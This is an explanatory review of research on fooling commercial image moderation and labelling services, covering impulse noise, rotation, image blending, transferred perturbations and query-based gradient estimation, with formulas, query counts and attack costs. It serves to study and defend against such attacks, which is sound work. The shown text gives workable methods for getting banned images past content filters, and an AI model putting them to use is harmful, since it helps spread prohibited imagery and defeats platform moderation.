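# Adversarial attacks on commercial image moderation services before generative AI, and what they taught about diffusion safety checkers

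## How commercial image moderation services worked and how researchers tested them

An image moderation service is a commercial product that checks pictures for material such as nudity or violence. By 2019 Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba all sold one through their cloud platforms, mainly to companies whose users upload more pictures than staff could review. These services rely on a classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples to score an image in each of several categories. Between 2016 and 2021 researchers repeatedly fooled commercial classifiers by altering pictures in ways that left the content immediately recognisable to a person. Those results gained a second use in 2022, when the text-to-image program Stable Diffusion came out with its own classifier, a safety checker that inspects each generated image before the user sees it.

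### What the customer bought

The customer's program sent an image or its web address to the provider's API (application programming interface, a fixed format for requests between programs) and got back a few lines of text. The model stayed on the provider's machines.

Two different products came in this form. A labelling service names what is in the picture. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), by Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, reports that Google labelled a photograph of a gazelle as mammal 92%, gazelle 91%, vertebrate 90%, and so on down to antelope at 83%. These labels don't indicate whether a website should show the picture, which is all a moderation service assesses. Google's moderation service, SafeSearch, rated each image for adult, violent, medical and "spoof" (meme-like) content. Robinson demonstrated it on a picture of avocado toast in *Filtering inappropriate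 content with the Cloud Vision API* (2016). All four ratings were low, with medical the highest because the shot was a close-up.

Both products have to classify images they have not processed before. Hash matching only finds copies of known images, by computing a short fingerprint of each upload and looking it up in a list of banned images.

Each provider decided what counted as a violation. Google trained its adult classifier not to flag nudity in medical, scientific, educational or artistic images, and a plain photograph of a knife or gun did not rate as violent. Amazon's service covered only explicit and suggestive content when AWS announced its launch in *Detect explicit or suggestive adult content using Amazon Rekognition* (2017). AWS (2019) added violence and disturbing scenes such as wounds and corpses. By November 2021, the list had grown to 35 sub-categories under 10 headings, according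 to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images* (2021).

The services returned their answers in different forms. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, recorded the form each of the five providers they tested used, along with the price of a thousand queries. A query is one image sent and the answer returned.

| Provider | Answer about sexual content | Number attached | Price per 1,000 queries, 2019 |
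|---|---|---|---|
| Google | One of five words, from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY | None | $1.50 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | True or false | Probability | $1.00 |
| Amazon | Named categories, such as "Explicit Nudity" or "Suggestive"; no label for a normal image | Score | $1.00 |
| Alibaba | Porn, sexy or normal | Score from 0 to 100 | $0.27 |
| Baidu | Porn, sexy or normal | Probability | $0.17 |

Robinson explains that Google's network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, which the service converts into a word. Customers never see the score. Baidu's *Antiporn Recognition* did return numbers, and its sample reply gives 0.000301 for pornographic, 0.000054 for sexy and 0.999645 for normal. These add up to exactly one, so one class can lose probability only if another gains it. Alibaba returned a recommendation to pass, review or block the image, along with a score for its confidence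 in that recommendation, so a 95 with a recommendation to pass means the image is almost certainly fine.

Some of these formats are still in use. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* still describes likelihood words, now for five categories. Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator, the Azure service that gives a true-or-false answer, in 2024 and will retire it in March 2027. Its successor grades images by severity.

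### From a score to a decision

The services rate pictures but leave removal to the customer, who chooses a threshold, the score above which the customer's own program acts. Robinson describes two policies for Google's verbal ratings. A customer who wants to avoid blocking innocent pictures removes only those rated VERY_LIKELY, while a more cautious one flags everything rated POSSIBLE or higher for review. AWS states that Amazon's service by default returned any label in which its model had at least 50 percent confidence. The image-hosting company Cloudinary built a filter on Amazon's service that automatically rejected adult content scoring over 50 percent unless the customer chose another figure.

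MSDN Magazine (2017), Microsoft's periodical for programmers, suggested allowing everything that scores under 0.7, flagging everything over 0.9, and having people decide the rest. Suppose a site adopts this rule and a user uploads a nude photograph that scores 0.94 (the scores in this example are invented). The site blocks it, so the user adds some grain and tries again. If the score falls to 0.82, the picture goes to a reviewer, who can still see that it is a nude photograph. If it falls to 0.65, the site publishes the picture without review. A more cautious site with a single cut-off at 0.5 would have blocked all three versions. The same alteration can therefore get past one customer's filter but not another's, even though both use the same model, so a researcher who tests the service alone has to assume a threshold.

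Probably few customers chose their thresholds with care. Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Threshy*, point out that the right threshold depends on the customer's own images and that developers had no systematic way to find it. A related study of questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points* (2020), by Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, quotes a developer who had lost track of what "score" meant. In Alibaba Cloud's documentation, *Synchronous detection* says that a higher score for a blocked image makes a violation more likely, but *Data returned by the ImAudit operation* says the reverse and strongly advises customers not to use the score at all. Microsoft's customers could rely on the built-in true-or-false answer instead, but YutongTie-9091 (2021), a moderator on the company's support forum, passed on word from the product team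 that Bing had developed the classifier and that the team had no details of what triggered a "true".

Scores also changed over time because providers updated their models at the same address, often without a version number. *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), a study of labelling services, reports that the top label for an unchanged image and the confidence in that label could both differ from one week to the next. A measured failure therefore describes the service on the date of the test. Careful researchers resend the original image alongside the altered one so that they don't mistake a model update for a successful attack.

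### Attackers, edits and queries

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misjudges it while a person still sees the original content. Li and colleagues define the term more narrowly, requiring a change too small for the eye to notice, though many of the images in their own experiments are visibly damaged. The broad definition is more useful for moderation because someone who posts a banned picture needs viewers to recognise it but can often accept lower image quality.

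Researchers repeatedly used two kinds of alteration. A simple edit is an ordinary image operation, such as noise, blur, rotation or loss of colour, that requires no knowledge of the model. To make a computed perturbation, the attacker searches for pixel changes that lower a model's score. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate these changes directly, because they can work out from the network how the score responds to each pixel.

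Customers of a cloud service have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model. An attacker who signs up as a customer has the same access. The attacker can proceed by trial and error, changing the image, sending it, and keeping the change if the output moves in the desired direction. Each trial takes one query. Li and colleagues cite the Boundary Attack, which starts from a badly damaged image and works back towards the original. It needed about 1.2 million predictions to produce one adversarial image against a standard research network. At the prices in the table, that many queries would cost about $200 at Baidu and $1,800 at Google.

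Coarse answers make such a search harder. If a hidden score falls from 0.97 to 0.95 but the label stays VERY_LIKELY, the attacker cannot tell that the score changed.

The other approach is transfer, in which an adversarial example made on one model fools another. The attacker computes the perturbation on a model that is free to download and sends only the finished image to the service. Transfer works when the two models rely on similar features, but the attacker cannot know beforehand whether they do. Simple edits avoid this problem because they need neither a substitute model nor any queries.

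### Measuring the damage

A bypass means little if the attack ruins the picture, so researchers report how similar the altered image is to the original. They usually measure this with PSNR and SSIM, where higher values mean greater similarity.

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, takes the difference between original and altered image at every one of those numbers, squares it, and averages the squares into a mean squared error (MSE). Then

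$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels. Hosseini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both give 20 to 40 decibels as the usual range for acceptable images. At 20 decibels the typical error is a tenth of the full scale from 0 to 255; at 40 it is a hundredth.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two images and averages the results. For a patch $x$ in the original and the same patch $y$ in the altered image,

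$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants (usually 6.5 and 58.5) that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. The index drops when light and dark no longer fall in the same places.

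SSIM can distinguish between image changes that have the same MSE and PSNR. In a grey patch of 10 by 10 pixels with an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, brightening every pixel by 10 makes each squared difference 100, so the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. Brightening only a single pixel of average brightness by 100 makes one squared difference 10,000 and leaves the other 99 at zero, which gives the same MSE and PSNR. The even brightening has an SSIM of 0.997 because it leaves the pattern intact, while the single bright pixel lowers the SSIM to about 0.72.

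Neither number measures whether a person can still tell what the picture shows. Li and colleagues note that people easily recognise a politician's face after an attack has changed many of its pixels. Conversely, an edit that covers the only offending detail can score well on both measures even though it leaves nothing to moderate.

### What a bypass rate counts

The main result of most of these tests is a bypass rate. This is either the share of correctly judged images that the service misjudges after they are altered, or the share of flagged images that it then lets through. The same rate can describe very different failures.

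Researchers used different criteria for a successful attack. Hosseini and colleagues counted a success when noise made Google return completely different labels, such as those for a bird instead of an airplane. They inferred that noise would also get inappropriate images past a filter, but they tested labels, faces and printed text, not SafeSearch ratings. Completely different labels are a real failure for a labelling service, but moderation needs a stricter test, a change from "unsafe" to "safe", and where to draw that line is a choice. If a service labels a pornographic image "sexy", the top label is wrong, but a site that blocks both classes still blocks the image. Li and colleagues' method counts any change in the top label as a success, but their experiments require the prediction to change completely, so a drop from VERY_LIKELY to LIKELY does not count.

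Researchers normally exclude images that the service missed before any attack, because the attack did not cause those misses. The resulting bypass rate therefore doesn't show how many banned images get through in total. Suppose two services each receive 100 banned pictures. One flags 90 of them and the other 60, and an attack then gets half of the flagged pictures past each service. Both have a bypass rate of 50 percent, but the first lets through 55 pictures (10 missed and 45 bypassed) and the second 70 (40 missed and 30 bypassed). Li and colleagues also dropped images on which a service was unsure, such as those that Google rated only POSSIBLE. This made the test harder for the attacks than a random sample would have been, because the remaining images had ratings that needed to drop further.

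Researchers must lastly choose how much visible damage to allow. Without a limit, almost any attack eventually succeeds, since pure static will pass every filter. Hosseini and colleagues added noise in steps until the service's answer changed. That procedure nearly guarantees a 100 percent success rate, so the useful result is how much noise was needed. When a study fixes the damage in advance, the useful result is the bypass rate. Success rates from the two designs are comparable only at the same level of damage, and even then PSNR and SSIM only approximate how visible the damage is, which only human viewers can judge.

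## Random noise and basic edits against image-labelling services, 2017 to 2019

On 7 April 2017, Hosseini and colleagues uploaded photographs with added random noise to the demonstration website for Cloud Vision, Google's image-labelling service. People could still easily recognise the objects, but Cloud Vision's top label for a teapot was "biology". Over the next two years, other groups tested noise, rotation and colour changes on Google's and its competitors' services, and proposed remedies.

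### Noise on Google Cloud Vision

The main experiment used impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values to their minimum or maximum. If $x_{i,j,k}$ is the value in row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue), the noisy value is

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j,k} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ x_{i,j,k} & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 255 & \text{with probability } p/2 \end{cases}$$

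where $p$ is the noise density. The formula treats the three channels separately, so most of the specks are coloured. At a density of 10 percent, about 73 percent of pixels ($0.9^3$) keep all three of their values.

The researchers tested 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. For each one, they recorded Google's labels for the clean photograph, then added noise at a density of 5 percent and sent it again. They raised the density by 5 percentage points at a time until the new labels were completely different from the originals, which they counted as a success. The average density at success was 14.25 percent, and by 35 percent the attack had worked on every photograph.

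Because the noise was raised in steps of 5 percent, an average of 14.25 percent means fewer than three noisy queries per photograph on average, a tiny fraction of what the Boundary Attack needed. But that attack was designed to find a change that people would hardly notice, and impulse noise is plain to see. Noise of density $p$ gives a pixel value $x$ an expected squared error of $p\,(x^2 + (255-x)^2)/2$. This is smallest for a middle grey, where the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(4/p)$. At 5 percent that is 19 decibels, so even the lightest noise in the experiment should put any photograph below the usual range of 20 to 40. At 14.25 percent the PSNR is at most about 14.5 decibels.

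Hosseini and colleagues relied on their own judgement that the pictures remained recognisable. Laboratory evidence supports that judgement, at least for similar noise and research networks. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for a fifth of a second each, asked them to choose one of 16 categories, and gave three standard networks the same task. People did clearly better than the networks on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. When the noise was strong, one network labelled almost every picture "bottle". Google's errors may have had a similar cause, since "ecosystem" was its top label for two quite different noisy photographs.

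The researchers also tested 40 portraits, 20 of women and 20 of men. Google stopped detecting a face at an average noise density of 23.8 percent. For printed text, they show a single example, which Google could not read at 35 percent. They report similar results for Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve to each value, but give no figures.

The researchers inferred that noise would defeat content filters but did not test this, although the same website also rated images for adult and violent content. The inference is plausible, but the noise density needed could be quite different. A labelling service chooses among thousands of names, many of them similar, whereas a moderation service looks for a few kinds of content. In that respect, a moderation service is more like the face detector, which withstood more noise. Li and colleagues later tested noise on moderation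 services.

In a companion experiment, *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) inserted an unrelated picture once every two seconds into three sample videos. Google's video-labelling service labelled each video as if it contained only that picture. In a longer study, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) attributed this to the service analysing only the first frame of each second, and recommended sampling frames at random.

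### Filtering the noise out

Outsiders could not retrain Google's model, so Hosseini and colleagues tried removing noise from the picture before sending it. Neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph tend to have similar values. Noise breaks this pattern, and a filter can partly restore it.

To remove impulse noise, they used a method that the lead author had helped to develop (Hosseini, Hessar and Marvasti, 2014, *Real-Time Impulse Noise Suppression from Images Using an Efficient Weighted-Average Filtering*). It first marks every pixel at either of the two extreme values as possible noise. Some of these pixels belong to the scene, such as those of a white wall. Impulse noise produces about as many dark specks as bright ones, so if one extreme outnumbers the other by more than three to one, the method treats pixels at the more common extreme as part of the scene. It gives each remaining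 marked pixel the value of the nearest good pixel, then averages over the surrounding square, with more weight on original pixels than on filled-in ones. On a standard test photograph with 80 percent noise density, this raised the PSNR from 6.4 to 29.6 decibels.

The filter also restored Google's labels. At 10 percent noise, Google had labelled the photograph of a gazelle as ecosystem, leaf, forest and flower. After filtering, it returned the same eight labels as for the clean photograph, each within one percentage point of its original confidence. It also found the faces and read the text in the examples where it had previously failed. Hosseini and colleagues report that, across all the ImageNet and face images, the restored versions got "mostly the same outputs" as the originals, but they don't say how many did not.

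This result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. The researchers knew which noise they had added and chose the filter to match, using the weighted average for impulse noise and a blur for Gaussian noise. A real service would have to work out which noise an image contained, if any. The researchers also give no results for clean photographs passed through the filters, although a service would have to filter everything its customers sent. The weighted average should do little harm to clean photographs because it leaves most of their pixels unchanged, but a blur removes fine detail from every picture.

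It is unclear whether Google took the advice. In May 2021, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson sent about five million altered pictures to the face detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google (*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, 2021). They used 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and counted an error whenever the number of detected faces changed. Google's detector handled noise better than the other two, but made more errors than Microsoft's overall. The researchers suggest that Google might remove noise before analysing a picture, but they could not check this. Dooley, Wei and colleagues later added three academic models and a different measure of error (*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, 2022). On one of their four image collections, noise was the hardest corruption for five of the six models, while Google's did worst on snow.

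### One hundred cats on four services

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, extended the noise experiment from one company to four, testing the labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller American firm that specialises in image recognition. They reduced 100 ImageNet photographs of cats to 224 by 224 pixels and applied four simple edits at four settings each: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, rotation with the corners filled in black, and colour removal, which either kept only the red, green or blue channel or converted the picture to grey.

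Goodman and Wei's main result is the escape rate, the share of cat images whose top label was no longer "cat". It reached 98 to 100 percent on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and about half on Amazon. They attribute the near-total failures to the two kinds of noise. The overall rates are therefore weak evidence about the effects of rotation or loss of colour, which they report mainly in graphs. They guess that Amazon did better because it processes images before classifying them.

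Goodman and Wei found that impulse noise at densities of only a few percent was enough to fool the services, far less than Hosseini and colleagues had needed on Google. Goodman and Wei's looser definition of success may explain much of this gap. They looked only at the top label, whereas Hosseini and colleagues required completely different labels. Under Goodman and Wei's rule, a service that labelled a noisy cat "mammal" would have failed, even though the label is correct. Google's top label was "mammal" even for the clean image of a gazelle. Goodman and Wei's pictures were also small, which may have made the noise more harmful.

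Before any edit, Amazon labelled 99 of the 100 cats correctly and Google and Clarifai 97 each, but Microsoft only 58. Goodman and Wei appear to have counted all 100 cats in the escape rate, so an edit that did nothing would already have scored 42 percent on Microsoft. This hardly affects the headline result, because strong noise made Microsoft miss the other 58 as well. The problem is much more serious for milder edits, where a rate of 60 percent could mean that the edit fooled Microsoft on only 18 of the 58 cats it had recognised. Microsoft scored 98 on 100 photographs of other animals, so its weakness seems to have been specific to cats. The researchers altered only the cat photographs, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other subjects.

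Goodman and Wei worked at Baidu X-Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu sold its own image classifier, according to Li and colleagues' survey of the market, but Goodman and Wei tested only competitors' services, so readers cannot tell whether Baidu's would have done any better. The omission is not evidence that the test was biased, and anyone with an account could have repeated the experiment.

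### Blending in a second photograph

Goodman and Wei also proposed an edit of their own, which they call image fusion. It lays a second photograph over the first:

$$\text{blend} = \alpha\, O + (1-\alpha)\, B$$

Here $O$ is the cat, $B$ is a background with plenty of fine detail, and $\alpha$ is the cat's share of the result. Escape rates rose to 98 to 100 percent on all four services, including Amazon, but fell as the cat's share increased.

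To explain why, Goodman and Wei looked inside VGG19, a research network whose design and weights are public. Its first layer slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a simple local pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour. They displayed these responses as images. For a blend with $\alpha = 0.2$, they report that a person could still make out the cat, but that the responses already contained much of the background and the cat's features were badly damaged.

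The arithmetic of the layer shows how this happens. Each filter computes a weighted sum of nearby pixel values plus a constant, so before the network discards negative responses,

$$f(\text{blend}) = \alpha\, f(O) + (1-\alpha)\, f(B)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the background's response counts four times as much as the cat's, and the gap is larger if the background also has sharper edges. Isolated specks of noise probably disrupt the same layer, because edge filters respond to abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

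This evidence comes only from VGG19, which may differ from whatever the four services were running. The displays show that the cat's features are weaker, but not that this caused the wrong label. Later layers could in principle recover a faint pattern, as human vision evidently does.

It is also unclear whether the services were wrong. If four fifths of a picture consists of something else, a label for the background is a reasonable answer, but the test counted it as a failure. This defence is weaker for moderation, because a filter that recognises only the background has failed if viewers can still make out a pornographic image in the blend.

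### Training on altered pictures

Goodman and Wei could not change the commercial models either, so they built a small substitute. They retrained VGG19 to distinguish four animals (tench, goldfish, white shark and cat), with 1,300 training pictures and 50 test pictures of each. They trained one version on ordinary photographs only and another with data augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. They rotated pictures by any angle, turned half of them grey, and flipped, resized and cropped them. When using the network, they also applied a noise filter and converted pictures to grey.

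Augmentation alone lowered accuracy on clean pictures slightly, from 99.5 percent to 98.5 percent, or two more errors in 200. The full set of defences raised accuracy on altered pictures.

| Edit | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Impulse noise | 50% | 95% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
| Loss of colour | 40% | 80% |
| Blending | 25% | 40% |

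The defence's filtering step helped against both kinds of noise but not against rotation, which required augmentation. A weighted average worked better on Gaussian noise, while a median filter worked better on impulse noise because it replaces each value with the middle one in its neighbourhood, which a few extreme specks don't shift.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Goodman and Wei compared filter sizes on the same 200 pictures they used to measure the defence, so they may have fitted the filters to those pictures. Telling four dissimilar animals apart is also much easier than choosing among the thousands of labels that a commercial service offers. Random guessing among four equally common classes is right 25 percent of the time. Blending had therefore reduced the undefended network to chance, and the defended network still mislabelled three in five blended pictures.

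### Turning the picture upright

Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), of the Manipal Institute of Technology in India, tested rotation alone in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*. They rotated 100 street-view photographs through a full circle in three-degree steps and sent every version to Google, about 12,000 queries in all. Small rotations reduced the number of high-confidence labels, and large ones removed most of them.

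To counter this, they put a second network in front of the service. They further trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on 41,372 street views to predict a picture's rotation angle. Their program then rotated the full-size photograph back and trimmed off the black border. Because the predictions were sometimes off by 180 degrees, leaving pictures upside down, the program passed each corrected picture through the network a second time. Google's labels for the corrected pictures were much closer to those for the original photographs.

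Apte and colleagues measured closeness by comparing labels and their confidence scores, and gave no credit for a different label with a similar meaning. In one example, "landmark" became "architecture", which is arguably just as accurate. Their error figures therefore overstate how often rotation made Google's labels wrong. They also state that rotation can get inappropriate images past a filter, but like Hosseini and colleagues, they did not test a filter.

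### What each remedy assumes about the next edit

All of these remedies worked on the edits they were designed for. A filter for impulse noise removes isolated pixels with extreme values, so there is nothing for it to remove when Gaussian noise shifts every pixel slightly. The rotation network depends on a picture having a recognisable upright position. A street has one because of its horizon and vertical walls, but a close-up of a body on a bed may not. Converting everything to grey makes colour changes largely irrelevant, but also discards colour that the classifier could have used. The reasoning behind noise filters in general fails for blending, because the second picture is itself a natural photograph in which neighbouring pixels have similar values.

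Geirhos and colleagues found little sign that training on altered pictures teaches a network to tolerate damage in general. They trained a version of ResNet-50 on pictures with impulse noise, and it did better than people usually do on that kind of noise. On uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person, it performed close to chance. The same happened when they swapped the two noises. They then trained networks on eight other kinds of picture and left out one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14 percent, when chance was about 6 percent and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70 percent.

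Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, disputed how general this failure was, pointing out that Geirhos and colleagues had used much heavier noise. They added a carefully chosen amount of Gaussian noise to half the training pictures. Their ResNet50's accuracy rose from 42.3 to 47.1 percent on blur, weather and digital corruptions it had never seen, and fell only 0.2 points on clean pictures. Accuracy on noise itself rose much more, from about 27 to 59 percent, as their averages imply.

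Commercial services may have changed in a similar way. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that converting images to greyscale now changes fewer than one in twenty verdicts at Google, Amazon and OpenAI, while noise still changes many.

Averages across several edits also overstate how well a defence works against someone trying to post a banned picture, because that person can switch to another edit when one fails. Across the five edits in Goodman and Wei's table, the defence raises average accuracy from 49 to 75 percent, but against an attacker who always picks the most effective edit, it raises accuracy only from 25 to 40 percent. By 2018, spammers were already using similar edits to disguise pornographic advertisements.

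## Computed perturbations against Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision, 2016 to 2018

A computed perturbation alters an image where doing so lowers the model's score most, so it should need a smaller change than random noise or rotation. Researchers between 2016 and 2018 could not see inside the commercial models, so they either computed perturbations on a free model and hoped these would also fool the commercial one, or used the service's outputs to infer which pixels to change.

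### Making the image on someone else's model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, started with 100 ImageNet photographs that five freely available networks (three versions of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all classified correctly. They made untargeted adversarial examples, which were meant to be given any wrong label, and targeted ones, which were meant to be given a specific label very different from the correct one, such as "window screen" for a viaduct.

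Untargeted examples transferred easily among the five networks. When the researchers computed the perturbation on one network, another recognised only 5 to 39 percent of the pictures, depending on the pair. When they used four networks together, the fifth recognised at most 6 percent. Targeted examples were much harder to transfer. Those computed on a single network made another network give the chosen label at most 4 percent of the time. Using four networks raised this to between 11 and 46 percent on the fifth.

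The team then tried Clarifai's labelling service, knowing nothing about its model or training data. They judged its labels correct for all 100 original images. They then sent 400 altered versions, with 100 targeted and 100 untargeted examples made on VGG-16 alone, and the same numbers made on an ensemble of four networks. Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai, though the researchers give no exact figure. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57 percent got labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2 percent got labels close to the target. With the ensemble, these shares rose to 76 and 18 percent. Clarifai's labels for the original viaduct image included bridge, arch and river, while its labels for the ensemble's version included window, wall and decoration.

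Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so Liu and colleagues had to decide what counted as "unrelated" or "close", and they describe no independent check. The ensemble's images were also more heavily altered. The average errors imply a PSNR of about 18 decibels for the ensemble's targeted examples and 21 for VGG-16's, so some of the rise from 57 to 76 percent may be due to the heavier alteration. The rise from 2 to 18 percent probably isn't, because the target labels still failed to transfer when the researchers strengthened the single-network perturbations in their own tests.

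These pictures were less degraded than the noisy ones that had fooled Google, which measured 14.5 decibels or less, but the changes were not tiny. Liu and colleagues could also fool a single network with smaller perturbations, above 42 decibels, but those transferred poorly.

### Why several models are better than one

To make a targeted example on several networks, Liu and colleagues searched for the altered picture $x^*$ that minimises

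$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, P_i(y^* \mid x^*)$$

where $P_i(y^* \mid x^*)$ is the probability that network $i$ assigns to the target label $y^*$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are equal and add up to one. The expression is smallest when all the networks are confident in the target label.

For any picture, a network's gradient is the direction of pixel changes that alters its score fastest. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so the most efficient change for one network does very little to another. However, the distance a picture could be moved before it was misclassified was fairly similar across networks. A large enough change therefore makes every network misclassify the picture, which is why untargeted examples transfer.

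VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region, where it gave a wrong label and the other networks did not. A search on VGG-16 alone can stop in such a hole and produce an image that fools no other network. A search on four networks is much less likely to stop there because the other three still label the image correctly. A targeted example has to reach the small region where a network assigns the target label. In the case the researchers plotted, these regions overlapped for the four networks in the ensemble and had nearly the same centre. The fifth network had a smaller region around the same point, so an image near the centre could fool it too.

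This is a good explanation, but there is little evidence for the shapes of the regions. The diagrams use one photograph of an anemone fish, and each covers only two of the many thousands of directions in which a picture can change.

### Transfer to four labelling services

Adversarial perturbations are more likely to transfer to a commercial service if the service was adapted from a free network. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that companies have good reason to adapt such networks, which are accurate and cost nothing. They also warn that very small perturbations may be lost when an image is saved, because common image formats round every colour value to a whole number.

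Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, assumed that the services ran adapted versions of freely available networks. Goodman took one such network, ResNet-152, and retrained only its final classification layer on labels from the service under attack. The attack then lowered the score for the correct label while pushing the output of the last feature layer away from its original value. If the service uses similar features, this should also disrupt its own classifier.

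The test used 100 cat photographs and the same four labelling services as Goodman and Wei's test of simple edits. Goodman reports success rates of over 90 percent with two queries per picture, although other passages in the same paper say "almost 90%". The PSNR stayed above 20 decibels. Microsoft's rate is again hard to interpret because its service missed many of the cats before any attack. Goodman compared the attack only with other computed perturbations, not with random noise of the same strength. Light impulse noise had already fooled most of these services, so it is unclear how much the computation added.

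Goodman also says that there were too few open models for recognising pornography or violence, which is the main objection to seeing transfer as a threat to moderation. This shortage is a serious problem for the ensemble method, which relies on several networks trained for the same task as the target. Disrupting general features might still work on a moderation service built from an ImageNet network. Neither Goodman nor Liu and colleagues tested this, because they attacked only labelling services.

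### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker without a suitable model can query the service itself. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient by sending slightly altered copies of a picture and comparing the scores. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the score that the model gives label $y$ for picture $x$, the estimate is

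$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i) \big]\, u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise with one number for every colour value in the picture, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The attacker sends two versions of the picture, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. The pattern gets a positive weight in the average if adding it gives the higher score, because it then points roughly in a useful direction, and a negative weight if subtracting it does.

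Suppose a picture has only two grey pixels and a moderation service gives it a "safe" score of 0.200. Unknown to the attacker, the score rises by 0.03 for each unit of brightness added to the left pixel and falls by 0.01 for each unit added to the right one. The true gradient is therefore (0.03, −0.01). With $\sigma = 1$, two random patterns might give these results:

| Pattern (left, right) | Score when added | Score when subtracted | Half the difference | Half the difference × pattern |
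|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.025 | (0.025, 0.013) |
| (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.176 | 0.224 | −0.024 | (0.010, −0.029) |
| Average | | | | (0.017, −0.008) |

The estimate gets the sizes wrong but both signs right, and the attack uses only the signs. It brightens the left pixel by one unit and darkens the right one by one unit, which raises the score to 0.240. With only the first pattern, the attack would have wrongly brightened both pixels. With more patterns, the average approaches the true gradient $g$, because for small $\sigma$ each term is close to $(g \cdot u_i)\,u_i$, and the average of this expression over all random patterns is exactly $g$.

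A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values, so testing each one in both directions would take 536,406 queries to estimate a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead made a rough estimate from a few dozen noisy copies at each step, then changed the image slightly and estimated again.

### What each level of access costs

Ilyas and colleagues tested their method on InceptionV3, a public ImageNet network, at three levels of access. They gave each photograph a random target label and let no colour value change by more than a twentieth of the full scale, which keeps the PSNR at 26 decibels or higher. The first two tests used 1,000 photographs each, and the last used 100. The costs in the last column are based on the price they quote for Clarifai's nudity detector, at least $2.40 per thousand queries.

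| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the service returns only the top label and its score, the attacker cannot see the target label's score unless that label ranks first. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target, such as a dog, and gradually moved it towards the original photograph while keeping "dog" as the top label. When the service returned no score either, they made a substitute by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often the target label was still returned. Each substitute score takes many queries, so the attack needs far more of them.

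Some attacks needed far more queries than the median. An earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives a mean of 24,780 queries when all scores are visible, more than twice the median. However, forcing one random label out of 1,000 is harder than evading a filter, where most people only need any answer that lets the picture through.

The evidence from Google Cloud Vision itself is much weaker. In the 2018 paper, the researchers altered one photograph, of skiers, until Google's top label was "dog", at 91 percent. The labels still included snow, winter and ice. The 2017 version also includes a rifle photograph for which Google stopped returning any gun-related label. The researchers allowed twice as large a change as in their main experiment. The two images show that the attack could work on a commercial labelling service, but the researchers give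 no success rate or query count for Google.

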